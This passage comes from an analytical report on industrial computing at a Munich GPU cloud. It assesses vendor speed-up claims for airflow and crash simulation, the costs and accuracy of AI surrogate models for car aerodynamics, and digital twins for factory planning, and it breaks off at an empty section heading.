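The whole mesh also has to fit in GPU memory. Oracle could not run a STAR-CCM+ case of 178 million cells on eight A100s with 40 gigabytes each, so the case must have needed more than 1.8 kilobytes per cell. Nvidia's *Siemens Builds the Industrial AI Operating System* mentions a case of 458 million cells on a single B200 server, which has about 3.1 kilobytes of memory per cell at that size. If typical cases need between two and three kilobytes per cell, one DGX B200 can hold 480 to 720 million cells and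 an RTX PRO server about half as many. That is enough for most cars. According to Nvidia, BMW's daily simulations have up to 100 million cells.

Even the best hardware may not speed up old code much. OpenFOAM has about a million lines, most of them written for ordinary processors. *Porting HPC Applications to AMD Instinct MI300A Using Unified Memory and OpenMP* (2024) examined a common workaround in which the GPU solves the large systems of equations while the processor still sets them up. If solving takes 60 percent of the time, even an infinitely fast GPU could make the whole job at most 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40 percent would still run on the processor.

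STAR-CCM+ runs entirely on GPUs for many kinds of flow, and Siemens keeps adding more. According to Siemens' *What's new in Simcenter STAR-CCM+ 2602?*, that release added GPU versions of the solvers for mixtures such as water and air. For some of the models that still lack a GPU version, users can divide the work between GPUs and CPUs. Others still need a CPU cluster, as Oracle pointed out, and the GPU servers in Munich have few CPU cores.

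### Why a crash is harder to divide

In an airflow simulation the car usually stands still and the air moves through a fixed mesh, whereas in a crash simulation the mesh represents the car itself. It covers every sheet of metal with small elements, perhaps ten million in all, and the solver calculates how they bend, tear and push against each other.

Crash simulations use much shorter time steps than airflow simulations. In the usual method, a step can't be longer than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres per second, so a five-millimetre element limits each step to one microsecond. Simulating a 0.12-second crash therefore takes 120,000 steps. Each step requires little computation, but the chips have to exchange results after every one, so a millisecond of delay per step adds two minutes to the run.

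The computing load also shifts during a crash simulation. Before the impact, the bumper and the radiator don't touch. A few milliseconds later they do, and the solver has to detect the contact, calculate the force between them and perhaps break a weld. It keeps searching for new contacts as the front of the car crumples, while almost nothing happens at the boot. The chips simulating the front therefore have more to calculate, and the others sit idle until they finish. GPUs work best when thousands of elements go through the same calculation, but in a crash some elements stretch while their neighbours fold or fail, which requires different calculations.

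Engineers can still use many machines at once by simulating separate crashes, for example at slightly different speeds and angles. They often do, because a small change in the starting conditions can make a beam buckle in a different direction. But the established crash programs were developed for CPUs. A DGX B200 has 112 CPU cores as well as eight GPUs, so it could run such a program, though the GPUs, the expensive part of the server, would be idle.

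Telekom said in 2025 that virtual crash tests would be possible in Munich, but it does not appear to have named the simulation software or published a result. One candidate is Radioss, a crash solver that Siemens acquired when it bought the software company Altair in 2025. The airflow results are of little use for estimating how fast a crash simulation would run there.

### The speed-ups of June 2025

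The three airflow results in NVIDIA's announcement of June 2025 predate the Munich cloud by eight months:

| User and program | Speed-up | GPUs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, Siemens Simcenter STAR-CCM+ | 30 times, transient flow around whole cars | Grace Blackwell, no number | No baseline |
| Volvo Cars, Ansys Fluent | 2.5 times, EX90 electric car | Eight Blackwell GPUs | 2,016 processor cores of equal cost |
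| Ascendance, Cadence Fidelity | 20 times, aircraft design | No type or number | No baseline |

The smallest figure, Volvo's, is the best documented. Ansys (2025), which makes the Fluent solver, had already published it in March. *Ansys Speeds Up Volvo EX90 Aerodynamics Simulations With NVIDIA GPU-accelerated CFD* (Slagter, 2025) reported that the total time fell from 24 hours to 6.5 hours, with one hour for meshing on CPUs and 5.5 hours for solving on GPUs.

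If the GPUs solved the case 2.5 times as fast as the processors, the processors must have taken about 13.8 hours to solve it. That leaves roughly ten of the original 24 hours for meshing and everything else, which Ansys and Volvo cut to one. By this reckoning, the GPUs saved about eight hours and the better workflow about nine, so a carmaker that rented GPUs but kept its old meshing routine would get less than half of the time savings.

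The run took 44 GPU-hours. A single DGX B200 in Munich has as many GPUs as the run used, so it should finish a comparable case in a similar time if the customer has a Fluent licence and prepares the mesh equally fast.

BMW's 30-fold speedup is harder to interpret. Early that same month, Nvidia's Ian Pegler told a Siemens conference in Detroit that BMW could run three times as many simulations "at equivalent cost", according to Digital Engineering 24/7's *NVIDIA-Powered Solutions Accelerate Innovation at Siemens Realize Live Americas* (2025). Both numbers may be right, because a server full of new GPUs can be 30 times as fast as an old CPU server and also cost ten times as much.

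*GPGPU Enhancements in Simcenter STAR CCM+ 2602*, by Volupe, an engineering firm that supports STAR-CCM+ users, reports a Siemens test that may be related. The test was a transient simulation of the BMW iX with 78 million cells. Volupe equated one GPU with about 384 CPU cores. At that rate, eight GPUs would run three times as fast as the 1,024 cores in the test, and a 30-fold gain would take 80 GPUs.

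The number of CPU cores equated to one GPU varies a lot between tests. The Volvo result is equivalent to about 630 cores per GPU. For the steady case of 458 million cells, NVIDIA equated one B200 server with more than 10,000 cores, or over 1,250 per GPU. Mesh size probably explains part of the difference, because GPUs gain more on large meshes. The processor cores also differ, and sellers can choose slow ones for the comparison. Ansys also advertised that two H200 GPUs were more than ten times as fast as a "four-CPU node system" on a DrivAer model.

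Ascendance, an aircraft designer in Toulouse, cut its simulation run times by a factor of 20 with software from Cadence. Nvidia did not say how many GPUs Ascendance used or what hardware they replaced. A factor of 20 would be unremarkable if Ascendance had previously run its simulations on a single workstation.

For a company deciding whether to rent, the most useful comparisons are those at equal cost. They show fairly similar gains of 2.5 times for Volvo and three times for BMW, which are solid but about a tenth of the headline figure.

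### Tests by others

The OpenFOAM contest provides the most independent comparison. Lesnik and colleagues measured how many cells a server updates per second. The best GPU version updated 58 million, about four times as many as the 14 million of the best standard CPU version. But engineers at Huawei rewrote how OpenFOAM uses memory on CPUs and reached 36 million, so the best GPU version was only 1.6 times as fast as theirs. The organisers are not entirely neutral, since one of them works for a Huawei subsidiary.

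The contest results probably understate how fast Munich's chips are, since most of the GPU entries ran on A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. In Oracle's tests of STAR-CCM+, the H100 was about twice as fast as the A100, and the B200 was about 1.5 times as fast as the H100. (Oracle's table labels the newest chips as H200s, but their memory matches the B200's.) If the same held for OpenFOAM, a B200 server would be about three times as fast as the A100 servers in the contest. However, Volupe saw only a slight improvement from the previous generation to the B200 in the BMW iX test.

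Oracle also compared the cost of simulating a racing car with 100 million cells, using its own server rental prices. The GPU servers were faster and considerably cheaper per run than the CPU servers. The comparison leaves out the price of the software, which can be substantial for a commercial solver. Oracle has an interest in renting out GPUs, but it also rents out CPUs.

The contest covered only steady flow, while the largest gains that vendors report are for transient flow. The GPU entries needed 10 to 15 times fewer servers than the CPU entries for a similar speed, but they did not scale as well. The fastest entry overall ran on a very large number of CPUs.

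GPUs can also speed up simulations of products other than cars. In Volupe's examples, one A100 simulated a million tablets tumbling in a drum in about three hours, compared with 18 hours on 64 processor cores. Fuel sloshing in a tank took 4.2 hours on one RTX 6000 Ada and 5.5 hours on 192 cores. The tank model had only 5.6 million cells, and most manufacturers' simulations are closer to that size than to a simulation of a whole car. The RTX 6000 Ada is the predecessor of the RTX PRO 6000 in Munich, so smaller simulations like this could suit the cards that T-Systems finds harder to sell.

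A company can also use faster machines to improve accuracy instead of saving time. In *Extreme Scale Automotive Aerodynamic Simulations*, Larsson, Grover and colleagues (2026) ran STAR-CCM+ on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee. They refined a DrivAer mesh from 200 million to a billion cells, tried time steps a tenth as long and checked the results against measurements on a physical model. Using five times as many cells makes each cell's edges only about 1.7 times shorter. Combining that mesh with the shorter time steps would take about 50 times the work for the same car, more than a 30-fold speed-up would offset.

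### What Siemens brings to Munich

Siemens sells its engineering simulation programs under the name Simcenter. One of them, STAR-CCM+, simulates fluid flow and heat, and others calculate stress, vibration or the behaviour of a whole system such as a drivetrain. In Telekom's announcement of November 2025, Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, said that Siemens would use the Munich cloud for its own work and also offer software on it as a service to customers and partners. He mentioned BMW and Mercedes-Benz as companies that could run simulations this way, though this does not mean they are customers of the Munich cloud.

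Offering software as a service would make Siemens a kind of reseller. A maker of roof boxes, for example, might need 12 airflow simulations a year. Its engineer would upload the shape, set the wind speed and start the run from an ordinary laptop. Siemens would rent the GPUs from T-Systems and charge the roof-box maker for software and computing together. If each run took as long as Volvo's, all 12 would occupy one eight-GPU server for less than three days, so the company may not want a full software licence.

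At the opening in February 2026, Kühn wrote about integrating the Simcenter portfolio into the Munich cloud, but did not list the programs. Kühn also mentioned GPU-based simulations, AI assistants and the Digital Twin Composer, Siemens's tool for virtual factories. Cedrik Neike, head of Siemens's industrial software and automation business, said the arrangement would drastically reduce customers' simulation times and was "already a reality" in Munich. Neike did not give a run time or name a customer.

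Siemens already had a suitable product in Simcenter X, which it introduced as a way to use STAR-CCM+ through a virtual desktop in the cloud (Siemens, 2024). By December 2025, the service also covered mechanical and system simulation (Siemens, 2025). In May 2026, Siemens announced an AI add-on for STAR-CCM+ that estimates results for new shapes (Siemens, 2026). Siemens does not appear to have confirmed that Simcenter X or the add-on runs in Munich.

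On its product page in November 2026, T-Systems offered GPU capacity for 3D simulations and named Siemens as a partner that integrates its platforms, but listed no Simcenter program. That month Bernhard included Siemens among the companies using the Munich cloud, which could mean that Siemens runs its own simulations there, sells them to others, or both.

A manufacturer that wants to run STAR-CCM+ in Munich may therefore have to ask Siemens or T-Systems what it can order. It could also rent bare GPUs and install the program itself, but it should check its licence first, because Volupe notes that STAR-CCM+ runs on GPUs only with certain licence types.

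### Daimler Truck's seven days

At Telekom's press conference in November 2026, Abolhassan said that Daimler Truck now needed less than one day to test new vehicle functions, instead of seven, Bernhard reported. This is the clearest claim about time saved by a Munich customer, but in Bernhard's account, Abolhassan did not explain which functions these were, what the test consisted of or which computers Daimler Truck had used before.

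The word "functions" suggests software, such as emergency braking or lane keeping, more than the shape of the cab. Developers often test such software by replaying recorded or simulated traffic scenes and checking how it reacts. If Daimler Truck does this, the work can be split almost perfectly among machines, because no scene depends on another. If a test had 20,000 scenes and each took four minutes to compute, eight machines would need just under seven days, and 64 machines of the same type would need about 21 hours. The cut could therefore come entirely from renting more machines, so it is not evidence that Munich's chips are faster than the old ones.

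What the cut is worth depends on how long the engineers need between tests. If they started a new test the moment the last one ended, they would get through about four rounds in a 30-day month with seven-day tests, and 30 with one-day tests. In reality they have to study the results, find the fault and change the software. The table assumes that they do this after each test and that the new test takes a full day:

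| Work between tests | Rounds a month, seven-day test | Rounds a month, one-day test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 30 | 7 times |
| 1 day | 3.8 | 15 | 4 times |
| 3 days | 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 times |
| 7 days | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 times |

With three days of work between tests, the team goes from three rounds a month to seven or eight. Halving the test time to 12 hours would add only about one more round. Cutting the work between tests from three days to two would instead add two and a half.

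## Designing parts with AI models that predict simulation results

GPUs shorten each simulation, but an engineer who wants to compare thousands of shapes still needs thousands of simulations. If six dimensions of a car's rear end can each take ten values, there are a million combinations. A surrogate model, which is an AI model trained on perhaps a few hundred finished simulations, can estimate the result for each combination in about a second. PhysicsX, a London company, sells software for this method and has brought it to the Munich cloud.

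### From 200 simulations to one shape

Suppose a carmaker wants to lower the drag of a new SUV by changing its rear end. Its engineers first decide what may change, such as the length of the roof spoiler and the slope of the underbody, and set limits for each dimension. Then they choose training designs that cover this range well. A grid with three values for each of six dimensions would take 729 designs. PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics* (2026) describes Latin hypercube sampling, which needs fewer designs. It divides the range of every dimension into as many steps as there are designs and uses each step once, so 200 designs cover 200 different spoiler lengths.

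The solver simulates all 200 designs, and the engineers train the surrogate on the results. PhysicsX has automated the simulation stage for its own models. Its pipeline runs hundreds of simulations a day in Siemens's STAR-CCM+ and checks that each one has settled and that its pressures are physically possible.

A search program then proposes thousands of new rear ends, and the surrogate scores them. Because the surrogate is a neural network, the program can also calculate how a small change in each dimension would affect the predicted drag, and use that to improve the shapes. Finally, the engineers run the best ten or so through the solver.

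They can't skip this last step, because picking the best of many predictions favours designs that the model overrates. Suppose 2,000 variants all had a true drag coefficient of 0.262, and the model's errors were random with a standard deviation of 0.004. The lowest prediction would probably be about 0.248, five percent below the true value.

Engineers can add the checked designs to the training set and retrain the model, which improves it near the candidates the search found. An estimate of the model's uncertainty helps them choose which designs to run through the solver next. PhysicsX repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off and treats a wide spread of results as a warning.

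### What the model learns

A common form of the learning objective, in symbols close to those of Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, is:

choose θ to minimise (1/N) × Σ ‖f(gᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖ / ‖yᵢ‖

- N is the number of training simulations, and Σ adds up the errors for all of them, from i = 1 to i = N.
- gᵢ is the shape of car number i, given as points on its surface.
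- yᵢ is the solver's result for that car, for example the pressure at each point.
- f is the neural network, θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, and f(gᵢ; θ) is its prediction.
- The double bars measure the size of a list of numbers: square each one, add them up and take the root.

If the solver gives 300, −400 and 0 pascals at three points and the network predicts 300, −300 and 0, the difference has size 100 and the solver's result has size 500, so the error is 20 percent. A network that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 100 percent.

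The formula contains no law of airflow. The network learns to imitate the solver, so if the solver slightly overestimates the drag of every estate car, a well-trained surrogate will too. To get the drag, the program either adds up the predicted pressure and friction over the surface, as a solver does, or has the network predict the drag directly.

These networks are far smaller than language models. The one that PhysicsX described in March 2026 had about 28 million parameters and would fit easily on a single GPU. Most of the computing usually goes into running the simulations that produce the training data.

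### When the training runs pay off

The following numbers are illustrative. A solver run costs 40 GPU-hours, close to the 44 that Volvo's took. The carmaker simulates 200 designs for training, spends another 400 GPU-hours on training the network and finally checks ten designs. Predictions cost almost nothing, since 2,000 of them take about one GPU-hour. The surrogate breaks even when the number of designs to compare reaches:

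(training runs + training + final checks) ÷ (one solver run − one prediction)

| | Trained from scratch | Adapted from a ready-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 200 | 40 |
| GPU-hours for these runs | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| GPU-hours for training | 400 | 40 |
| GPU-hours for ten final checks | 400 | 400 |
| Total GPU-hours | 8,800 | 2,040 |
| Break-even | 220 designs | 51 designs |

The carmaker would need 80,000 GPU-hours to compare 2,000 variants with the solver alone, about nine times as many as with a surrogate trained from scratch. For 150 variants, the solver would need only 6,000 GPU-hours, so training a surrogate from scratch would waste money. The right-hand column is based on PhysicsX's claim, discussed below, that a ready-trained model cuts the training runs by 80 percent. It excludes the licence fee.

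Faster predictions hardly change this result. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) points out that the break-even point cannot fall below the number of training runs, at least if each costs as much as the run it replaces. Customers can therefore learn little about their savings from a vendor's claim that a surrogate is 100,000 times faster than a solver.

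The comparison above also favours the surrogate, because its predictions are less accurate than the solver runs it replaces. *Breakeven complexity* (2026) proposes comparing a learned model with a solver setting that is equally accurate and needs less compute. If a coarser mesh matched the surrogate's accuracy in 10 GPU-hours, and the carmaker checked ten finalists either way, break-even would rise from 220 designs to 840. A company would also have to pay for the search for a good network configuration, which *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) leaves out of its break-even formula.

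Published break-even points vary widely. *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport* (2026) reports 917 and 781 evaluations for two test problems. *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) reports about 2.3 million for a model that determines where a load-bearing part needs material. Generating its data took 168 days of computing on one H100 GPU, and the final training run took 16. By those figures, each use saves only about seven seconds of GPU time. The paper argues that the model is still worthwhile because it lets people without large computers explore many designs.

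A large site like the one in Munich helps most by shortening the wait for training data. One pod simulating 64 designs at a time could finish all 200 in about 20 hours, while a single eight-GPU server would need six weeks.

### Accuracy on familiar kinds of car

Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *CarBench*, compared 11 models on DrivAerNet++, a public collection of 8,150 steady airflow simulations of cars. They measured the error in surface pressure on 1,154 cars that the models had not trained on, using an A100 GPU. Four of the results show the range:

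| Model | Pressure error | Time for 10,000 surface points |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 38% | 1.5 milliseconds |
| RegDGCNN | 20% | 232 milliseconds |
| Transolver | 15% | 30 milliseconds |
| AB-UPT | 14% | 31 milliseconds |

Elrefaie and colleagues used a version of AB-UPT that its developers had trained. When they trained the model themselves on DrivAerNet++ alone, the error was 15 percent. The best models are all transformers or close relatives of transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. In a transformer, every part of the car can influence the prediction for every other part, which suits airflow because the shape of the bonnet affects the pressure at the boot. A full car surface in the dataset has about 455,000 points, and the Transolver models took 1.2 to 1.9 seconds to process them all.

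Pressure errors in different places partly cancel when drag is calculated, so a 14 percent pressure error leads to a smaller percentage error in drag. *ShapeBench* (2026), a test of programs that search for better shapes, used a Transolver model trained on 1,200 simulations from DrivAerStar. The model's average error was 2.4 percent, presumably for drag. On a car with a drag coefficient of 0.262, that is about 0.006, several times the differences of one or two thousandths that carmakers look for. The model may still rank similar shapes correctly, because errors they share cancel when the shapes are compared. However, it is better suited to narrowing 2,000 shapes down to 20 than to choosing among those 20.

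### Cars unlike the training set

In most published tests, the new cars are close relatives of the training cars. Researchers take a few original cars, stretch and bend each into thousands of variants, and then split the variants at random. A carmaker starting a new model line faces a harder problem. PhysicsX measured the difference by withholding every variant of certain original cars. The drag ranking in the table is a correlation, so 100 percent means that the model put the cars in exactly the right order and zero means that its order was no better than chance:

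| Dataset | Original cars | Pressure error, familiar cars | Pressure error, new cars | Drag ranking, familiar cars | Drag ranking, new cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-SUV | 2 | 5% | 10% | 97% | 83% |
| DrivAerNet++ | 3 | 13% | 20% | 94% | 69% |
| PhysicsX's own | 260 | 15% | 39% | 81% | 77% |

Pressure predictions look least accurate on PhysicsX's own dataset because its withheld cars differ most from the training cars, which also makes it the most realistic of the three tests. The ranking remained much more accurate than the pressure predictions, and designers need the ranking more.

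Elrefaie and colleagues found a similar drop between body styles. A Transolver trained on estates and fastbacks (cars whose roof slopes down to the tail in one line) had an error of 17 percent on notchbacks, which have a separate boot. When trained on estates and notchbacks, it had an error of 49 percent on fastbacks. The second training set was less than half as large as the first, so the test can't separate the effect of the unfamiliar shape from the effect of having less data.

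A different solver can hurt predictions even more. The SHIFT-SUV model's score for ranking cars by drag fell from 83 percent on new cars from its own dataset to 8 percent on DrivAerNet++, which has different cars and a different simulation method. When PhysicsX trained one model on all three datasets and labeled each result with its simulator, the score on new DrivAerNet++ cars rose to 74 percent. So one surrogate can learn to predict results from several simulators, but it needs training examples from each.

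Adding training data improves the models' accuracy only slowly. In PhysicsX's tests, training on ten times as many designs cut the error in predicted drag for new cars by about a third. The company hopes to reduce the average error to 0.005 with around 100,000 designs, but that would still be larger than the improvements carmakers look for.

### Adapting a ready-trained model

A manufacturer can fine-tune a model already trained on many cars instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a few of the manufacturer's own simulations. PhysicsX's business depends heavily on how well this works.

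Nerrise and colleagues, a Siemens team, tested it with five models trained on 436 simulations from DrivAerML, a public set of variants of a single notchback. The table gives the pressure errors of one of the better models, GeoTransolver, on two other datasets:

| New simulations | DrivAerNet++, fine-tuned | DrivAerNet++, from scratch | SHIFT-SUV, fine-tuned | SHIFT-SUV, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
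| 0 | 127% | – | 85% | – |
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 34% | 24% |
| 10 | 21% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| 40 | 17% | 17% | 6% | 5% |
| 80 (79 for SHIFT-SUV) | 16% | 17% | 5% | 5% |

Without any new simulations, the model was useless, and on DrivAerNet++ it did worse than predicting zero everywhere. Fine-tuning it on ten simulations, with ten more to decide when to stop training, recovered most of the lost accuracy. But a model trained from scratch with the same simulations did about as well. Across all five models and four datasets, fine-tuning on ten simulations beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons of pressure and friction predictions.

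Fine-tuning also made the models less accurate on the cars they were originally trained on. After fine-tuning on ten DrivAerNet++ simulations, GeoTransolver's error on its original cars had risen from 4 to 20 percent. The team reduced this to 6 percent by mixing similar old simulations into the training and ignoring corrections from the old simulations that conflicted with the new data. A carmaker that wants one model for both its old and new cars would need a similar method.

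PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics, Part II* (2026) reports much better results for PX-Car-Aero-v1, a model trained on 33,203 simulations of variants of 444 cars. PhysicsX adapted it to a production-grade SUV with 21 adjustable dimensions, simulated with a more accurate method than the one used for the original training. The test asked which of two variants had less drag, a question a coin would get right half the time:

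| Simulations of the new SUV | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 77% | 52% |
| 25 | 86% | 68% |

To reach 85 percent, the fine-tuned model needed about 84 percent fewer simulations than the one trained from scratch, and PhysicsX rounds the typical saving to 80 percent. On DrivAerML, which other researchers created, the saving was only 30 to 70 percent. A customer budgeting cautiously would use the lower range. With a 50 percent saving, the break-even example would need 100 training runs and break even at 111 designs instead of 51.

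The Siemens and PhysicsX results can both be right, because the Siemens team's models were trained on variants of one car and PhysicsX's were trained on 444 different cars. PhysicsX also found that fine-tuning worked better as it added more cars to the original training data. However, PhysicsX tested its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the main test because the SUV and most of the training data are proprietary.

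### PhysicsX in Munich

PhysicsX trains its own models on the Munich cloud and also offers manufacturers a platform that runs there. It announced the platform's "availability" on the cloud on 4 November 2025, three months before the site opened (PhysicsX, 2025). Two weeks later, it formed a three-year partnership with Telekom. PhysicsX says that under the agreement, T-Systems helps manufacturers start using the cloud and the platform, and engineers from both companies work at customers' sites. Manufacturers can train private models on the platform with their own data.

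PhysicsX's *From Compute to Capability* (2026) announced on the cloud's opening day that the platform was live. PhysicsX's chief executive, Jacomo Corbo, said the company was training its largest models in Munich, and Kühn named it as a user. But PhysicsX does not appear to have published how many GPUs it uses there, how long training runs take or which manufacturers use the platform there. The opening-day announcement promised "massive performance gains" without giving a figure. Six months after the opening, PhysicsX presented PX-Car-Aero-v1 but did not say where it had trained the model. It offers the model on its platform, so Munich customers can presumably use it.

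In *Engineering at the Speed of AI*, PhysicsX also names the sailing team GB1 as a partner and says it works with the aerospace, semiconductor, automotive, materials and energy industries. One of its data scientists told Microsoft that processes that used to take days could happen almost instantly. In *PhysicsX raises $300M at $2.4bn for AI physics simulation*, Dina (2026) reported a similar claim of days cut to seconds. The claim is believable for a single prediction, since the Transolver models in CarBench took less than two seconds for a whole car surface, but it leaves out the days or weeks of simulation before the first prediction. According to Subhani (2026), in *AI scale-up PhysicsX comes to Singapore with ambition to accelerate industrial innovation*, the $300M came from Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, and PhysicsX has since opened its Asia-Pacific hub in Singapore.

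PhysicsX also depends on Siemens, a partner that competes with it through its own AI add-on for STAR-CCM+. PhysicsX generates its training data with Siemens's solver and used Siemens software for an earlier model, LGM-Aero, as NAFEMS's *Siemens and PhysicsX collaborate to transform engineering with AI-Driven physics simulations* describes.

### Why the manufacturer's archive matters

A model can learn roughly how air flows around a car from a public dataset, but not how one manufacturer's solver settings affect the result or how its next SUV differs from the cars in the dataset. The manufacturer's old simulations, which it has already paid for, may contain both kinds of information. If the carmaker in the example found 150 suitable runs in its archive, it would need only 50 new ones, and break-even would fall from 220 designs to 70.

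General Motors shows that such an archive does not have to be huge. *Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogate Modeling using NVIDIA PhysicsNeMo on Mid-Sized SUV GM Dataset* (2026) describes a surrogate model for production SUVs that was built from simulations of 102 variants.

Many archives are probably less useful than they look. A company may have saved storage by keeping only the drag figure from each run and deleting the pressures, which leaves one number per car for training instead of hundreds of thousands. Engineers may have changed the mesh or the turbulence method over the years without recording it. They also tend to simulate shapes they expect to be good, so the training data contains few bad ones and the model can't identify them when the search program generates them. Kühn reported that at the Munich opening, Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence,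 said European industry had so far made only limited use of its data for AI.

Even well-known datasets contain mistakes. When PhysicsX checked DrivAerNet++, it found that the friction forces pointed the wrong way on every car and that a second error had corrupted them further on the estates and notchbacks. A manufacturer should expect to spend time on similar checks before it trains a model. It also has to be willing to put some of its most sensitive design data on a rented computer.

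A manufacturer with a usable archive can test a surrogate before paying for new simulations. It would set aside every run of its most recent car, adapt the model to the runs of older cars, then add the recent car's runs five at a time and see how quickly its drag ranking improves. If the manufacturer set aside random runs, variants of the recent car would end up in the training set, and the test would make the model look much more accurate than it will be on the next new car.

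## Digital twins of factories

After settling a product's design, a manufacturer has to plan how to make the product. Mistakes in a factory are expensive because production usually stops until workers have moved the machines and the new arrangement works. A digital twin lets planners find some of those mistakes on a computer first.

Suppose the pump maker from the earlier example has a robot cell, a fenced area where a robot arm lifts pump housings off a rack and presses bearings into them. Each pump takes 60 seconds. The planners want to cut this to 48 seconds by moving the rack closer and speeding up the arm.

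### From drawings to a working model

The planners first collect the layout of the hall and 3D models of its machines. Building plans are rarely enough because they show the hall as the architect drew it. Many companies also use a laser scanner, which measures the positions of millions of points on walls, pipes and machines to within a few millimetres. The machine models usually come from the manufacturers and contain far more detail than a planner needs, down to the threads of the screws.

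NVIDIA's *Developing an AI Factory Digital Twin with an Agent-Assisted Workflow* (2026) describes building digital twins of data centres. Developers have to combine site plans, equipment models and engineering requirements, and AI agents now help them do this. The German cloud was meant to have such a twin too. In June 2025 NVIDIA said that engineering teams would use Cadence's software to simulate the whole site.

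The models come from different design programs, which store shapes in different ways. Companies can convert them to OpenUSD, an open format that the animation studio Pixar developed for its films. An OpenUSD scene is a tree of named objects, so a robot might have the address /Hall3/Line2/BearingCell/Robot. The hall's file can point to a separate file for the robot. If the hall has 40 robots of the same type, all their entries can point to that one file, and the planners need to replace it only once when the manufacturer corrects the model.

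OpenUSD also keeps changes in layers. To try the new rack position, a planner creates a layer that contains only the rack's new coordinates and puts it on top of the existing scene. An electrician can plan cable routes in another layer at the same time. If the new position doesn't work, the planner removes the layer with the new coordinates, and the rack returns to its old place.

Conversion can introduce scale errors, because one design program may work in millimetres and another in metres. OpenUSD records the unit of each file but does not rescale the contents by itself, so a careless import can produce a robot a thousand times too large. A missing weight is harder to spot than a wrong size. OpenUSD can store masses, joints and collision shapes, but design files often contain only the geometry, so someone has to add the rest from data sheets or measurements.

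The last step, if the company needs it, is to connect the model to the running plant. If 500 machines each send 20 readings ten times a second, at eight bytes per reading, they produce less than a megabyte per second, which an ordinary company line can carry. Matching each reading to the right object in the model is harder, as with the SAP records.

### What companies call a twin

Companies use the term "digital twin" for models with very different abilities:

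| | 3D view | Simulation | Twin with live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Shapes and positions | Also weights, speeds, processing times and rules | Also current readings from the plant |
| A question it can answer | Does the rack fit there? | How many pumps an hour would the line make? | What should the line make next, now that one machine is running slowly? |
| What keeps it accurate | A new scan after every rebuild | Also new measurements when the process changes | Also a working connection to the machines |

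A model of an unbuilt factory can only be a simulation, because there is no live data. Even in an existing plant, live data is often unnecessary. To decide where to put a rack, planners need an accurate layout and typical processing times, both of which can be a month old. Live data is more useful for decisions that change by the hour, such as which order to bring forward when a machine fails. A company can save a lot of money by settling which decisions the model will support before connecting every machine.

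### What Omniverse adds, and why it needs graphics chips

Omniverse is a set of software libraries, so most manufacturers encounter it inside other companies' products. The libraries read OpenUSD scenes, draw them realistically, calculate how objects slide and collide, and let several people work in one scene at once. Siemens and the engineering company EDAG build on them. In November 2026, the American automation company Rockwell connected its factory simulation software to Omniverse so that engineers could model larger systems (McLeod, *Rockwell Integrates Emulate3D Virtual Twin Software with NVIDIA Omniverse*, 2026).

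T-Systems had worked with Omniverse before the Munich cloud existed. Langkamp's *T-Systems announces Digital Twin Offering, powered by NVIDIA Omniverse* introduced an earlier service on a European cloud platform, which a large, unnamed German carmaker was already using.

Drawing a factory realistically takes a lot of computing. A 4K picture has 8.3 million pixels, and smooth movement needs about 30 pictures a second. If the software follows four rays of light for each pixel, it has to trace about a billion rays a second and find which surface each one hits. A detailed hall might consist of 100 million triangles. The software sorts them into nested boxes so that it can find the right triangle in roughly 27 steps instead of checking them all, which still adds up to 27 billion steps a second for one viewer. The RTX PRO 6000, unlike the B200, has ray-tracing hardware that carries out these steps.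 Nvidia's software reduces the load by tracing fewer rays and filling the gaps with an AI model.

The planner needs only an ordinary laptop, because the data centre can send the finished pictures as video. Distance adds little delay. A signal takes about six milliseconds to travel through 600 kilometres of fibre and back, and a new picture appears only every 33 milliseconds.

But answering some of the most valuable questions about a factory hardly requires a GPU. To predict a line's output, a program can simulate only events, such as "housing 812 leaves the milling machine", and skip the time between them. A week's production of 5,000 pumps might involve 50,000 such events, which a laptop can process in seconds. The graphics chips are worth paying for when several people need to inspect a realistic model of the hall together, when contact between objects matters, or when the company wants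 artificial camera images to train inspection systems or robots. This may be one reason T-Systems has found these chips harder to sell.

### Testing the new robot cell

In the model, the pump maker's planners move the rack, load the faster robot program and run the arm through its whole movement. At each small step, the software checks whether the arm touches anything. The arm comes within ten centimetres of a control cabinet, which the planners consider enough clearance.

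They can also test the cell's real control program, which runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that tells machines when to move. They connect the program to the virtual cell, open the virtual fence door and see whether the arm stops. Technicians still have to repeat the safety tests on the real cell, but by then they should have fixed most of the programming mistakes.

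The planners then simulate the whole line. Before the robot cell, a milling machine shapes the housing, and afterwards a tester checks the pump for leaks. Assuming there is enough room between the stations for waiting pumps, the slowest station sets the pace:

| | Today | Faster robot cell | Faster cell, with repeated leak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machine | 50 s | 50 s | 50 s |
| Robot cell | 60 s | 48 s | 48 s |
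| Leak tester | 55 s | 55 s | 58 s |
| Pumps per hour | 60 | 65 | 62 |
| Gain | – | 9% | 4% |

The faster cell could handle 75 pumps an hour by itself, 25 percent more than today, but the line gains only nine percent because the leak tester can't keep up. If the company also bought a second tester, the milling machine would become the limit at 72 pumps an hour. Results like this justify simulating the whole line, and a 3D view would not have revealed them.

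If the planners go ahead, workers move the real rack over a weekend and technicians load the new robot program. The real robot never stands exactly where the model has it, so the technicians measure reference points, correct the program by a few millimetres and run it slowly at first. Afterwards the planners compare the cell's real times with the predicted times. If a pump takes 51 seconds instead of the predicted 48, they correct the model before they use it again.

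### How the model could mislead the planners

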